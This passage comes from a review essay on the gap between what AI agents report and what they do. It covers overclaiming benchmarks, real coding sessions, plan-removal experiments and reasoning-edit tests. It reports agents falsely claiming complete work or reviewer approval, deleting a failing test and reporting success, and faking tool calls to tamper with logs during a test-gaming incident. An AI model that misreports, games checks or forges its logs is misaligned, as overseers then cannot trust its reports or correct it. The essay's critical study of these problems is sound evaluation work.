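| Privacy | Find and mask personal data before analysis | 4% | 0–12% |
| Cross-reference | Read three sources individually, compare, then decide | 20% | 0–100% |
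| Interleaved reporting | Read, report findings, then move on | 63% | 0–100% |
| Audit trail | Record a reason for each decision | 97% | 88–100% |

The six models, which the paper calls frontier models, all date from 2024 or 2025. They are GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, Llama 3.3 from Meta and Mistral Small from Mistral. Developers have since replaced them several times, so the rates may be a poor guide to current agents. Compliance also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The 20% for cross-referencing comes almost entirely from Claude Sonnet 4, which complied every time, while three of the others never did.

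A more basic problem is that the 0% for file reading may not measure obedience. The paper quotes the default prompt as "check these files". If that was the whole request, an agent that checked all 50 files in one batch did what it was told. However, the paper also describes the task as "read each file individually", and Claude Sonnet 4 could hardly have agreed to a procedure that nobody had mentioned. The paper does not print the full prompts, so it is unclear whether the agent in the 0% runs was told how to read the files.

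Results from the other conditions leave the question open. Individual reading rose to an average of about 60% when the prompt added a claim to authority ("as a senior auditor"), 75% when it added a deadline ("deadline tomorrow") and 66% when it explicitly prohibited batch reading ("do NOT batch read"). It would be surprising if a deadline made agents choose the slower method, especially if it worked better than forbidding the faster one. One possible explanation is that the prompts differed by more than the quoted phrases.

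Two further experiments are equally ambiguous. When Shin removed the batch tools, individual reading rose from 0% to an average of 74.7% across three models, but an agent without a batch tool has to read files one at a time whatever its instructions. A single correcting message fixed all 30 default sessions in which Shin tried it, which would happen whether the agents had been ignoring the instruction or were receiving it for the first time.

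The explicit prohibition gives cleaner evidence because the prompt clearly ruled out the batch method. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini then read every file individually, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small came close, at 93% and 90%. Llama 3.3 reached only 10%, and GPT-4o stayed at 0%. Most of these models therefore followed a plain instruction about method, but some disregarded it. The privacy result is also harder to explain away, because the order of work was part of that task and the agents had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. They still skipped the required sequence in 96% of sessions.

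### Does rewarding text produce the gap?

Shin's explanation starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training chat models in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the answers they prefer more likely. If the reward depends only on the text of an answer, while the benefit to the user depends on what the agent did with its tools, then "I have read each file" earns the same reward after 50 separate reads as after one batch call, so the training does not favour the honest version.

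This much is sound, and it identifies a real weakness in any grader that checks only final messages. The paper's first theorem is the stronger claim that the gap is inevitable. But equal rewards only show that training *allows* a gap. To show that training produces one, the last step of the proof assumes that agents will drift towards whichever behaviour takes the least effort. That may well be true, but the paper doesn't prove it.

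The theorem also requires a reward that ignores behaviour entirely, and Shin accepts that it does not cover training that scores tool use. Smyth and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning for agents may reward the final state of the task or a judgement of the whole trajectory, and that neither reward depends only on the text. Such training can still leave the agent's report unchecked. For example, a grader that only runs the program may give full marks to an agent that repairs the program and then exaggerates how thoroughly it tested the repair.

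Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations but test neither. The first, which resembles Shin's, is that graders favour a convincing summary, so an honest admission of incomplete work may even score lower than a false claim. The second doesn't depend on what the grader can see. If the training tasks were easy enough that the agent always did the work it reported, it could learn simply to say that it had finished, and its reports would be true until it met a task so long or tedious that finishing took much more effort. On this account, giving the grader the full log would not have prevented the problem, because the training logs contained no false reports.

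According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs on OverclaimBench and gave a misleading report in 93.6%. Nobody can say how much the honesty training helped without a version of the same models that lacked it. But learning to admit that a task is impossible does not seem to have taught these models to admit that they had left a task unfinished when they could have completed it.

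The variation in compliance across task types fits Shin's explanation, since human graders probably like to see reasons for decisions and cannot see the order in which an agent masked personal data. It also fits the simpler explanation that agents readily do what is easy for a language model, such as writing a sentence of justification. Separating the two would require varying the reward during training and checking whether compliance changes with it, which no experiment in the paper does.

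### What the undetectability theorem proves

In the paper's second theorem, Shin concludes that no human or machine, "present or future", can detect the gap from an agent's text alone. If this were right in general, reading agents' reports would be pointless.

The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. Let Y be the agent's text, B its behaviour and f(Y) any judgement that a reader forms from the text. Then

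I(B; f(Y)) ≤ I(B; Y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity tells you about another. A reader cannot get more information about the behaviour out of the text than the text contains. This is true, but it leaves open how much the text contains.

To reach a figure of zero, Shin looks at a residual,

D = B − E[B | Y]

which is what remains of the behaviour after subtracting everything that the text predicts. Shin then assumes that D is statistically independent of Y and concludes that I(D; f(Y)) = 0. The conclusion is already contained in the assumption. It amounts to saying that the text does not reveal the part of the behaviour that the text does not reveal.

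The assumption that D is independent of Y is also much stronger than it looks. In the simplest case, B is 1 if the agent followed the procedure and 0 if it did not. Suppose that agents who write detailed reports followed the procedure 90% of the time, and agents who write vague ones 50% of the time. D is then either 0.1 or −0.9 for a detailed report, and either 0.5 or −0.5 for a vague one. Because these values depend on the kind of report, D is not independent of Y and the theorem does not apply, even though a reader who trusted the detailed reports would be right nine times in ten. For a yes-or-no measure, the assumption holds only if the text gives no information about compliance or establishes it with certainty. Most real reports probably fall somewhere in between.

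In OverclaimBench, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time otherwise. A brief that names the defect is therefore strong evidence that the agent read the relevant lines, and a tester who knows what to look for can check the brief for it without opening the log.

Shin also tested human readers and takes the result as confirmation. Nine people without special expertise read the text of 29 pairs of sessions and sorted them into genuine, partial and false compliance. They agreed with one another only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.130, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and their majority vote recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Random guessing among the three labels should get about five right, so a score of zero suggests that the readers shared a mistaken idea of what compliance looks like,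 not just that the text lacked useful information. Language models given the same text averaged between 40% and 53%, and the best reached 60%, against about 33% for guessing, so the text evidently carried some information, though too little to rely on.

If an agent writes the same words whether or not it followed the procedure, readers cannot tell from its final message whether it did. An organisation can check this in the tool logs, but only if it has kept them.

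### Reports from real coding sessions

Test tasks can exaggerate a problem, so it helps to look at what agents tell users during actual work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 coding sessions for Transluce, which makes software for analysing agent transcripts. The sessions came from a public collection and from Transluce's own use of coding agents. In about 2% of them, or roughly 170, the agent severely oversold its success.

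In one case, the agent had to update a set of tests, which are small programs that check whether the main program still works. One test kept failing, so the agent deleted it. The agent noted the deletion in its private reasoning, but its summary to the user listed the tests as converted, with a tick beside them. Zhang also found agents that falsely claimed to have approval from a reviewing agent. Such claims defeat the purpose of a review, because a person who relies on the reviewer sees the same words whether or not the reviewer approved the work.

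The 2% figure is compatible with the much higher rates on OverclaimBench. Zhang counted only severe cases, in sessions covering whatever work people gave their agents, while Smyth and colleagues set long, tedious reviews that encourage shortcuts. Smyth and colleagues also cite Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of misalignment episodes. Because that percentage is a share of misalignment episodes only, it doesn't show how likely any given report is to be false.

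*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies the false claims in these reports. Of the false claims it analyses, 235 (69.3%) overstate success. In the largest group, with 110 claims, the agent called work complete when part of the request was still undone. In another 71, the agent promised that the software would behave in a certain way under some condition, and it did not.

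Some of these agents had performed their checks. One merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the code to a new branch (a separate line of work) in the main project, when the request concerned a branch in a contributor's own copy of the project. Another agent had to replace a text box with a drop-down menu. It changed one form, confirmed that the program still built, and announced that all changes were in place. But the page had separate controls for adding and editing entries, and those still used text boxes. In both cases the log would show that the agent ran a check and passed it, but the check was unrelated to the error.

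This is a difficulty for any audit that works through a list of required steps. *OctoBench* (2026) uses such a list to test how well coding agents follow the instructions that come with a scaffold and a code repository. Its software records the full trajectory, and a language model answers yes-or-no questions about whether the agent kept to the rules. This catches agents that break a rule but still produce a correct program, which a test of the program alone would miss. But the result depends on how the questions are worded. The agent with 225 passing tests would satisfy "Did the agent run the tests?", which has a clear answer in the log. Asking "Did the agent check that the work reached the right place?" would have caught the error, but somebody has to think of that question beforehand. Rules about care or thoroughness are even harder to audit because software cannot count them, so the audit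 depends on another model's judgement.

### Steps that are in the log and may still be empty

Log audits also depend on the log being genuine. Shin treats tool logs as independent of the agent's account because the software writes them, not the agent. This is usually reasonable, but Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while trying to game a test. Some agents expected a scorer to inspect their trajectories and tested ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. Auditors should therefore use records that the agent cannot write to.

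Even a genuine tool log can make an agent's work look more thorough than it was. In 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the lines. A rule that required agents to open every file would have passed all of these runs. Requiring them to read every line would not ensure a complete report either, because agents that had read all the evidence for a planted defect still left the defect out of their report about one time in six.

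Smyth and colleagues looked more closely at how this happens by giving a model a single file with a faulty mathematical proof and asking for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model approved the proof but restated the faulty step correctly, replacing the weaker condition on the page with the one the standard argument needs, without mentioning the change. In the same reports, the model claimed that it had checked the argument line by line and that every step came with a justification, although the faulty step was the only one in the file without one. The researchers suggest, as an interpretation, that the model may have recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the version in front of it.

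A tool log would show nothing wrong with such a run, because the file was in the model's context before the model wrote its report. The review was empty if the model would have approved any proof that looked roughly like this one, since reading the file then made no difference to the verdict. If the model would have rejected a proof with a more obvious error, the review had some effect but failed in this case. The log would be the same in both cases, and so would any score for how closely the run followed its plan.

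The best compliance result in Shin's study leaves the same uncertainty. Agents recorded a reason for their decisions in 97% of the audit-trail sessions, but they may have written the reason first and been guided by it, or decided first and then written a reason that fit. A tester needs a removal test or an edit test to find out which happened.

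## Experiments that remove, add or reorder a step

Removing the plan from an agent's instructions usually makes its results worse, even when the agent had followed little of the plan. Liu and colleagues found this in 21,120 runs of the programming scaffold SWE-agent, the most detailed set of removal tests on agent plans. They changed the plan in the instructions and counted how many bugs the agent fixed with each version.

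### Scoring how closely a run follows its plan

SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: navigation (finding the relevant code), reproduction (writing a test that fails because of the bug), patching, and validation (testing the patch). Liu and colleagues compared this plan with seven alternatives on 497 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs reported in open-source software. They used four models, all from 2025 or earlier: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small coding model.

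To measure compliance, their software assigns each action in a trajectory to a phase. Writing a new test counts as reproduction if the agent has not yet changed the program, and as validation if it has. Three fractions then make up the score:

Phase compliance = planned phases that appear in the run / all planned phases

Order compliance = longest sequence of planned phases that first appear in the right order / all planned phases

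Phase fidelity = planned phases / (planned phases + other kinds of work that appear)

Plan compliance = (phase compliance × order compliance × phase fidelity)^(1/3)

In one of the paper's sample runs, the agent began writing reproduction tests at step 1, read through the code from step 5, changed it at step 8 and tested the repair at step 10. All four phases appear, so phase compliance is 4/4. Listed in the order of the plan, the first appearances are at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest rising sequence is 1, 8, 10, so order compliance is 3/4. If the run contained no other kind of work, phase fidelity is 4/4 and

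Plan compliance = (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.91

The agent did not fix the bug. In another sample run, the agent read the code, changed it and submitted the change without writing any tests. Phase compliance and order compliance are both 2/4, and the score is 0.25^(1/3) ≈ 0.63, which seems high for an untested repair. An agent that completes all four phases in order and also runs the project's existing tests scores only 0.8^(1/3) ≈ 0.93, because those tests are not in the plan. Liu and colleagues consider these extra tests useful, so the score can drop when an agent does useful work.

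With the standard plan, Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1 complied more closely in the runs where they fixed the bug. For DeepSeek-V3, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-5 mini complied slightly less closely in the runs where it fixed the bug, apparently because it skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones. A correlation between compliance and success therefore partly reflects how hard the problems were. Experiments that change the plan but keep the same problems avoid this.

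### Taking out the plan or one of its phases

The table compares each altered plan with the standard one for three of the models. DeepSeek-R1 needs separate treatment.

| Change to the plan | GPT-5 mini | Devstral-small | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan removed | Small loss | Small loss | Substantial loss |
| Reproduction removed | Clear loss | Clear loss | Loss |
| Validation removed | Large loss | Smaller loss than without reproduction | Slight loss |
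| Existing tests added at start and end | Small loss | Small loss | Larger loss |
| Summary of changes added | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Patching moved before reproduction | Moderate loss | Moderate loss | Slight gain |
| Plan repeated every five steps | Gain | Gain | Gain |

GPT-5 mini performed much worse when its plan lacked only validation, and only slightly worse when it had no plan. Neither version included an instruction to validate, but without a plan, GPT-5 mini fell back on a workflow from its training that usually included testing the repair. A model may take a plan that ends with the patch to mean that it can stop there.

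The reproduction phase gives more direct evidence that leaving a step out of a plan can discourage agents from doing it. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out only reproduction. A tester who deletes a step and sees worse results can therefore conclude that the shorter list is worse, but not necessarily that requiring the step helped.

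The large loss without validation is still good evidence that testing repairs helps GPT-5 mini, which otherwise submitted faulty patches that it might have caught and revised. The true effect may be larger, because GPT-5 mini probably still did some validation under the shortened plan. Its average phase fidelity was about 0.68, which means its runs typically included more than one kind of work outside the plan. DeepSeek-V3 tended to skip validation when not told to do it, and it lost little when validation was removed from the plan.

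Some of the changes in both directions were due to chance. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times with identical instructions, the outcome varied on 19% (GPT-5 mini) to 42% (DeepSeek-R1) of problems. Without a plan, the four models together solved 96 problems that they had not solved with one. Only 31 of these remained after the researchers excluded problems whose outcomes had varied.

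In those 31 cases the standard plan seems to have done harm. With the plan, the agent wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing its repair to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and got the repair right. Liu and colleagues warn that the model may have remembered the published fix from its training, in which case skipping the test was safe only because the model already knew the answer.

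### When a plan helps an agent that does not follow it

DeepSeek-R1 followed the standard plan less closely than any other model, yet its performance fell the most when Liu and colleagues removed the plan. DeepSeek-V3 also skipped phases or did them out of order, and its performance fell substantially too. An auditor who saw how often these models departed from the plan might have wrongly concluded that it had no effect and could be removed.

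The DeepSeek-R1 results have a serious flaw, however. When the researchers removed only the reproduction phase, the model wrote its tool requests as ordinary text in 349 cases. The scaffold could not execute them, and the runs ended after repeated errors. The same thing happened in 413 cases when the researchers instead added a request to summarise the changes at the end. Asking for a closing summary is very unlikely to make a bug harder to find, so these runs mostly show that small changes in wording could stop DeepSeek-R1 from using its tools. They provide very little evidence about the effects of reproduction or summaries.

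Liu and colleagues instead attribute the loss without any plan to the model settling on a repair too early. They may be right, but a model whose tool use is so sensitive to its instructions is a poor basis for a general conclusion. DeepSeek-V3 is a better example because they report no comparable trouble with its tools.

Without a plan, both DeepSeek models mostly read some code, changed it and stopped. Their runs were longer and more complex when they had a plan. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan can steer the agent's reasoning at each step even when the agent doesn't follow it properly. For instance, a model told to reproduce a bug might read the bug report more closely but never write a test that reproduces the bug.

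A less surprising possibility is that these models followed the plan poorly but did follow parts of it. If DeepSeek-V3 tested its repairs in some runs with the plan and in hardly any without it, those tests may account for much of the difference. A better experiment would keep the plan in the instructions but use software to block validation. Any remaining advantage over having no plan would then have to come from something else.

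If a plan works partly by keeping the agent going for longer, adjusting the results of a removal test to account for agents that did the removed step anyway would credit the step with gains it did not produce.

### Adding, moving and repeating steps

The added summary is close to an empty step for fixing the bug. Devstral-small carried out nearly all the phases of the longer plan, including the summary, but solved about as many problems as before. This is unsurprising because an agent writes the summary after finishing the repair. The summary may still help the person who has to approve the change.

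Regression tests are existing tests that programmers run to check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. When these were added to the plan, success rates fell slightly for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which often ran them already, though the drops may be due to chance. The rate fell more for DeepSeek-V3, which had not often run them. Liu and colleagues think the long test output at the start of a run led the model to focus on problems with the test setup instead of the bug. If so, an extra check can lower the success rate by filling the context with irrelevant material.

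When the researchers moved patching ahead of reproduction, DeepSeek-V3 solved 196 problems instead of 191. It showed no gain on the problems with stable outcomes, where its success rate went from 38.3% to 38%. Devstral-small usually kept the old order despite the new instruction, but it solved moderately fewer problems. If that loss is real, it is another case in which changing an instruction affected the result without changing the order of the steps much.

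Repeating the standard plan every five steps improved results for all the models, but it raised the compliance score only for DeepSeek-V3. Liu and colleagues say the reminders stopped agents from wandering off, for example into unrelated folders. The score would not reflect this, because reading any file counts as navigation, even an irrelevant one, and order compliance depends only on when each phase first appears. The reminders may well have made agents follow the plan better in a way the score does not measure.

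Liu and colleagues checked whether the findings applied elsewhere by using SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems that models are less likely to have seen in training. Compliance was 13% lower on average. The models solved so few of the problems that the researchers kept only 31, each of which at least one model had solved with the standard plan. This selection favors the standard plan, because some of those successes will have been lucky and no problems were chosen for being solved with the other plans. The smaller test is therefore weak evidence about which plan works best.

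### Separating a plan's content from the extra text

A plan can still help an agent that ignores it. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested whether any text of the same length would work as well, using agents that served simulated retail customers. Some agents received a plan written in advance for the specific task. Others received a placebo made of words from the shop's policy in random order, with the same word count and surrounding tags as the plan. A third group received nothing extra.

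In 265 matched pairs of runs, agents with the real plan succeeded 7.17 percentage points more often than agents with the placebo (90% interval 1.15 to 13.36). Agents with the placebo succeeded 1.89 points more often than agents with no plan, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain therefore seems to have come from the plans' content. It was 13 points in the half of tasks that required more actions and about 2 points in the simpler half.

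The average depends a good deal on which models it includes. Qwen gained 13.3 points from the real plan, while Kimi lost 1.5, although the two had almost the same success rate without a plan. Qwen and DeepSeek Flash gained the most, and leaving out either one widens the interval enough to include zero. There is also no record of whether the person who wrote the plans had seen the correct sequence of actions. If they had, the plans may have contained part of the answer.

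Zhang and colleagues also had each model write its own plan before starting, which tests planning as a step the agent carries out rather than a plan it is given. Qwen did 17 points better with its own plan than with the placebo. The other three models in the main comparison did somewhat worse with their own plans than with the supplied ones, though the differences could be due to chance. The evidence that a good plan helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that requiring an agent to write one helps.

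Two years earlier, researchers at Arizona State University had used a placebo to test the thoughts that ReAct agents write between actions. In *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, they replaced the thoughts in the worked examples with generic encouragement to take a deep breath and work step by step. The agents then imitated these examples while playing the text-based household game from the original ReAct paper. *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025) added a version with no thoughts to the comparison.

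| Model | No thoughts | Placebo thoughts | Real thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.3% | 30% | 27.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 44% | 41% | 50.7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 70.0% | 36.6% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus (2024) | 43.3% | 30% | 56.6% |

The researchers' view that the content of the thoughts made little difference fits the results for GPT-3.5-Turbo. GPT-4 completed 6 more of the 60 tasks with the placebo than with real thoughts, a ten-point difference that could easily be chance. But Claude Opus completed 34 of 60 tasks with real thoughts and 18 with the placebo. That difference is hard to attribute to chance, so the content seems to have mattered a great deal for that model.

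Every model did worse with placebo thoughts than with no thoughts, so the placebo was not a neutral substitute. Real thoughts raised Claude Opus's score by 26.6 points over the placebo, but by only 13.3 over no thoughts. GPT-4 did far better with no thoughts than with either real or placebo thoughts, so for that model the required step had a large, harmful effect.

Moving all the thoughts to the beginning of each worked example raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate from 27.6% to 46.6% but lowered Claude Opus's from 56.6% to 50%. Interleaved thoughts may have helped the older models so little partly because the models often followed a thought with an invalid action. GPT-3.5-Instruct did so 40% of the time.

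Bhambri and colleagues repeated the experiment in a simulated web shop, but no version succeeded more than 8% of the time, so no kind of thought could outperform another by much. The models in both experiments are also very old now.

### Removing a component can change other things too

Many systems carry out planning or reflection in software instead of asking the model for it in the instructions. Removing that software is a different test from removing an instruction, because the software may choose the next action itself, whereas a written plan works only if the model responds to it. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) studies an agent of this kind that plays Battleship. The agent has 40 shots to sink ships hidden on an 8×8 board, can ask up to 15 questions about where they are, and sometimes gets false information.

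The simplest version estimates where the ships are, fires at the square most likely to contain one, and won 27 of 54 games. Jung and Son then added a planning component, which considers possible shots and questions and picks those that should narrow down the ships' positions most. This version won 40 games without using a language model, raising the win rate by 24.1 percentage points.

Jung and Son describe the 95% intervals around these win rates as separate, though they overlap slightly (37.1–62.9% and 61.1–83.9%). By an ordinary significance test, so large a difference would still arise by chance only about 1% of the time. A more serious problem is that the planning version asked about 12 questions per game and the simple version asked none, so some of the gain must come from the answers. Jung and Son reply that the planner chooses and times its questions well. This is plausible, but checking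 it would require a version that asks as many questions at random.

Jung and Son next added a reflection component, which changes the agent's strategy when its predictions keep turning out wrong. The agent won 30 games with reflection switched on and 31 with it installed but switched off, compared with 40 for the planning version. Installing the component had changed the rules for asking questions, and the agent asked about 8 per game instead of 12. So nine of the ten lost games had nothing to do with reflection itself, and the tenth could easily be chance.

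The near-tie between 30 and 31 wins might still hide larger effects that cancel out. On individual boards, reflection raised or lowered a measure of shooting accuracy by up to about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Jung and Son think reflection helps when the agent is persistently confused and hurts when a brief dip in confidence would have passed anyway. This is reasonable, but each board accounts for only three games and one revision can alter every later move, so even random revisions would help on some boards and hurt on others.

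Finally, they let a small language model write some of the strategy changes. It did so on 4.3% of turns, and the agent won 29 of 54 games, compared with 31 for the version without revisions. In an earlier comparison of only 18 games, the version with the language model had won 11 and the version without revisions 9. The weak result applies to occasional revisions by a small model. When GPT-5 mini made every decision in the same game, without any of the other components, it won 42 of 54.

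*AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar figure for planning in a very different setting. AblateCell is an agent system that tests biology software by reproducing a published model's results, then disabling parts of the model to see which ones matter. One agent plans the work and another writes and runs the code. When the researchers merged the two into a single agent, the share of tasks completed fell by 23.5 percentage points, from 88.9% to 65.4%, and the average cost rose from $6.30 to $9.80.

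Xia and colleagues attribute the loss to the single agent struggling to keep track of its context and to inefficient trial and error. The comparison therefore tests division of labour as well as planning. A single agent can still make plans, and a second agent might help simply because its context contains less clutter. The result supports using two separate agents but doesn't show how much the plan contributed.

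Their other removal tests show that whether a step seems empty can depend heavily on which outcome the tester measures. AblateCell normally uses earlier results to decide which part of a model to disable next. When the researchers made it choose at random, the share of tasks it completed fell by only 0.8 percentage points, but its accuracy in identifying the five most important parts dropped from 93.3% to 53.3%. A tester who looked only at completed tasks would have called the selection step empty, even though it greatly improved accuracy.

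### A difference of one task

Removal tests on a small number of tasks can easily give the wrong answer. In *It's Not the Size*, Cho (2026) tested a four-stage scaffold (plan, execute, verify and recover) on a model with about two billion parameters. The agent attempted each of 24 tasks once. Removing verification, along with the recovery stage that depends on it, seemed to raise the success rate from 83.3% to 90.9%.

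Both versions completed 20 of the 24 tasks, but errors left two of the shorter version's runs without a score, so its success rate was calculated as 20 out of 22. Timing also helped the shorter version on one task. Three tasks required a web search, and the search service's traffic limit blocked the full scaffold on all three but the shorter version on only two. On the 21 tasks that needed no search, the full scaffold completed 20 and the shorter version 19.

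Cho treats the apparent benefit of removing verification as an artefact of the traffic limit. This is surely right, but the corrected result also depends on a single task, and the planning result does too. Without the planning stage, the agent completed 19 of the 24 tasks instead of 20, because it wrote a 248-character summary where the limit was 200. With a plan that repeated the limit, it wrote 193 characters.

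Cho reports that planning contributed 24.7% of the scaffold's total gain, or one of the four tasks gained. The explanation is plausible, since a plan that restates a limit could well help a small model respect it. Repeating that task with and without the plan would be an easy way to check. In Liu and colleagues' study, even the most consistent model changed its outcome on 19% of problems across three identical runs. At that rate, four or five of Cho's 24 tasks would change outcome across three runs of the full scaffold.

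## Experiments that change what the step says

Removal tests reveal little about how an agent uses a step it carries out. Edit tests can reveal more if it is clear which decision the edited step implies. For this reason, Somov and colleagues chose tasks in which a fixed rule turns the step into an answer, so each edit implies exactly one answer.

### Tasks in which the step determines the answer

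| Task | Input | Step | Edit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | A student's answer | Rubric of true-or-false items | Flip an item | Grade |
| Fact-checking | A claim and evidence | True-or-false answers to questions about the claim | Flip an answer | Supported or refuted |
| Table checking | A statement and a table | Formal query that tests the statement | Swap a column or operator | True or false |
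| Code tracing | A short program and its input | Line-by-line record of the variables | Change a value | The program's output |

The researchers tested twelve open models from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families, with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. Each model wrote the step and then the answer. The researchers then edited the step, put it back as if the model had written it, and had the model write only the answer again, with the same input.

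M and Y are again the step and the answer, here as the model first wrote them. M* is the edited step, Y* is the answer after the edit, and C is the rule that turns a step into an answer. The two main measures are:

Consistency before editing = share of cases in which Y = C(M)

Consistency that survives editing = share of cases in which Y = C(M) and Y* = C(M*)

In one chemistry example, a student explains why removing each successive electron from silicon takes more energy. The rubric has eight items, and the grade is the number marked true. Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one item, on how potential energy relates to ionisation energy, from true to false. The edited rubric implies a grade of 6, and the model answered 6, so this case counts towards both measures.

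In another example, the model marked four rubric items true but gave a grade of 6. When the researchers supplied the correct rubric, in which only two items are true, the model answered 2. Somov and colleagues rightly present this as a successful correction, but the case fails both measures because the model had added up its original rubric wrongly, so its first grade did not match that rubric.

### How often the answers followed the edits

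These are the averages over the twelve models:

| Task | Consistent before editing | Consistent after editing | Consistent both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Table checking | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Code tracing | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between how often a model's answer is consistent with the step before editing and how often it is consistent both before and after. They put this gap at around 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the four tasks, though the averages over all twelve models are 18, 24 and 24. On the fourth task, table checking, the gap is about 7 points. They conclude that models often seem to rely on a step but fail to update their answer when the step changes.

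The gap is a poor measure of this because it would appear even if no model ever ignored an edit. Suppose a model always uses the rubric but adds it up correctly only 60% of the time, and its mistakes before and after the edit are independent. It will be consistent before the edit in 60% of cases and both before and after it in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, a gap of 24 points. In general, a model that applies the rule correctly with probability p will have a gap of p(1 − p).

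Comparing consistency before and after the edit avoids this problem. On chemistry grading, consistency fell only from 63% to 58%, so most of the gap there may come from bad arithmetic. On table checking, it rose by 19 points. It fell by 15 points on fact-checking and 16 on code tracing, where the answer did seem to follow the step less often after an edit.

The clearest case is the largest model, Qwen3-235B. On code traces, it was consistent in 74% of cases before editing, in 17% after editing, and in 16% both times. Unrelated mistakes at its original rate would have produced a gap of about 19 points between the first and last figures, but the actual gap was 58. Larger Qwen models generally had larger gaps on this task. Somov and colleagues think that models that are good at code work out the result from the program itself rather than the trace.

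They also found that models were more likely to follow an edit that corrupted a correct step than one that corrected a wrong step. The gap was largest in chemistry grading and table checking, and small in fact-checking. This would be a problem for human oversight, since people who step in usually want to correct something. However, the researchers corrupted steps that the model had got right and corrected steps that it had got wrong, so the two kinds of edit were tested on different cases. The cases the model got wrong were probably harder, and a model that struggles to fill in a rubric may also struggle to draw the right conclusion from a corrected one. Giving every model both a correct and a corrupted step for the same case would show whether this explains the gap.

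### Ignoring a step that is wrong

In one of the paper's code examples, a program adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the intermediate value is 4 and the output is 8. The researchers change the 4 in the trace to a 7, so the trace now leads to an output of 14. A model that checks the program and answers 8 counts as a failure, even though the program does return 8.

Whether a model should follow an edited step depends on why the step changed. A teacher who alters a rubric item wants the grade to change with it. But an agent that finds a false line in its own notes should normally go back to the source, as with Khanzadeh's contradicted premises. The standard prompts did not tell the models that anyone might have edited the step, and Somov and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have read the conflict as an inconsistency in the prompt. On fact-checking, the models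 also had good reason to trust the input over the checklist, since the eleven models tested both ways were right 82% of the time without a checklist and about 61% with one.

The set-up gave the models little chance to deal with the conflict. The researchers had switched off the Qwen models' reasoning mode, and after an edit each model had to complete a line such as "Final grade" immediately, without explaining why it disagreed with the rubric or adding up the items in writing. Some failures clearly came from difficulty with calculation, since passing the checklist to an external tool that calculated the answer closed most of the gap.

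When models can continue reasoning after a false step, they often correct it. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took problems that nine open reasoning models could all solve. They interrupted each model's reasoning, inserted a mistake such as an invented mathematical fact, and let the model continue. On nearly all problems, most models still reached the right answer in a majority of eight attempts.

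Irrelevant or misleading insertions could more than triple the length of the reasoning, so the models were doing much more work to get back on course. A tester who looked only at the answers would miss this and might call the altered steps empty. Accuracy fell when another model paraphrased the reasoning without changing its content. The paraphrases had removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", which seem to help these models notice mistakes. An edit test therefore needs a paraphrased version of the original step for comparison, or the tester may mistake an effect of style for an effect of content.

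For an auditor, it also matters whether a model corrects a false step openly. If the refund agent's review concludes that a refund is due and the agent then refuses without explanation, the refusal may be right but the review is misleading. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, built this distinction into an edit test of twelve open reasoning models. They started the model's reasoning with a flawed argument for a wrong answer and let the model finish. To count as faithful, an output had to meet two conditions:

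- The reasoning and the answer support the same conclusion, or the model identifies the flaw that made it change its mind.
- The reasoning or the answer differs from what the model produced without the flawed argument.

The model's original output also had to be coherent. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because the text switched from one conclusion to another without explanation. Mathematics and code had the lowest scores, perhaps because a model must correct a wrong step there before it can finish, and models often did this without mentioning it.

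That 49.7% probably includes some good behaviour. Under the second condition as written, a model still fails if it openly explains the flaw and returns to its original reasoning and answer, because neither has changed. Han and colleagues report that failures of this condition were the less common kind, so these failures do not explain most of the result.

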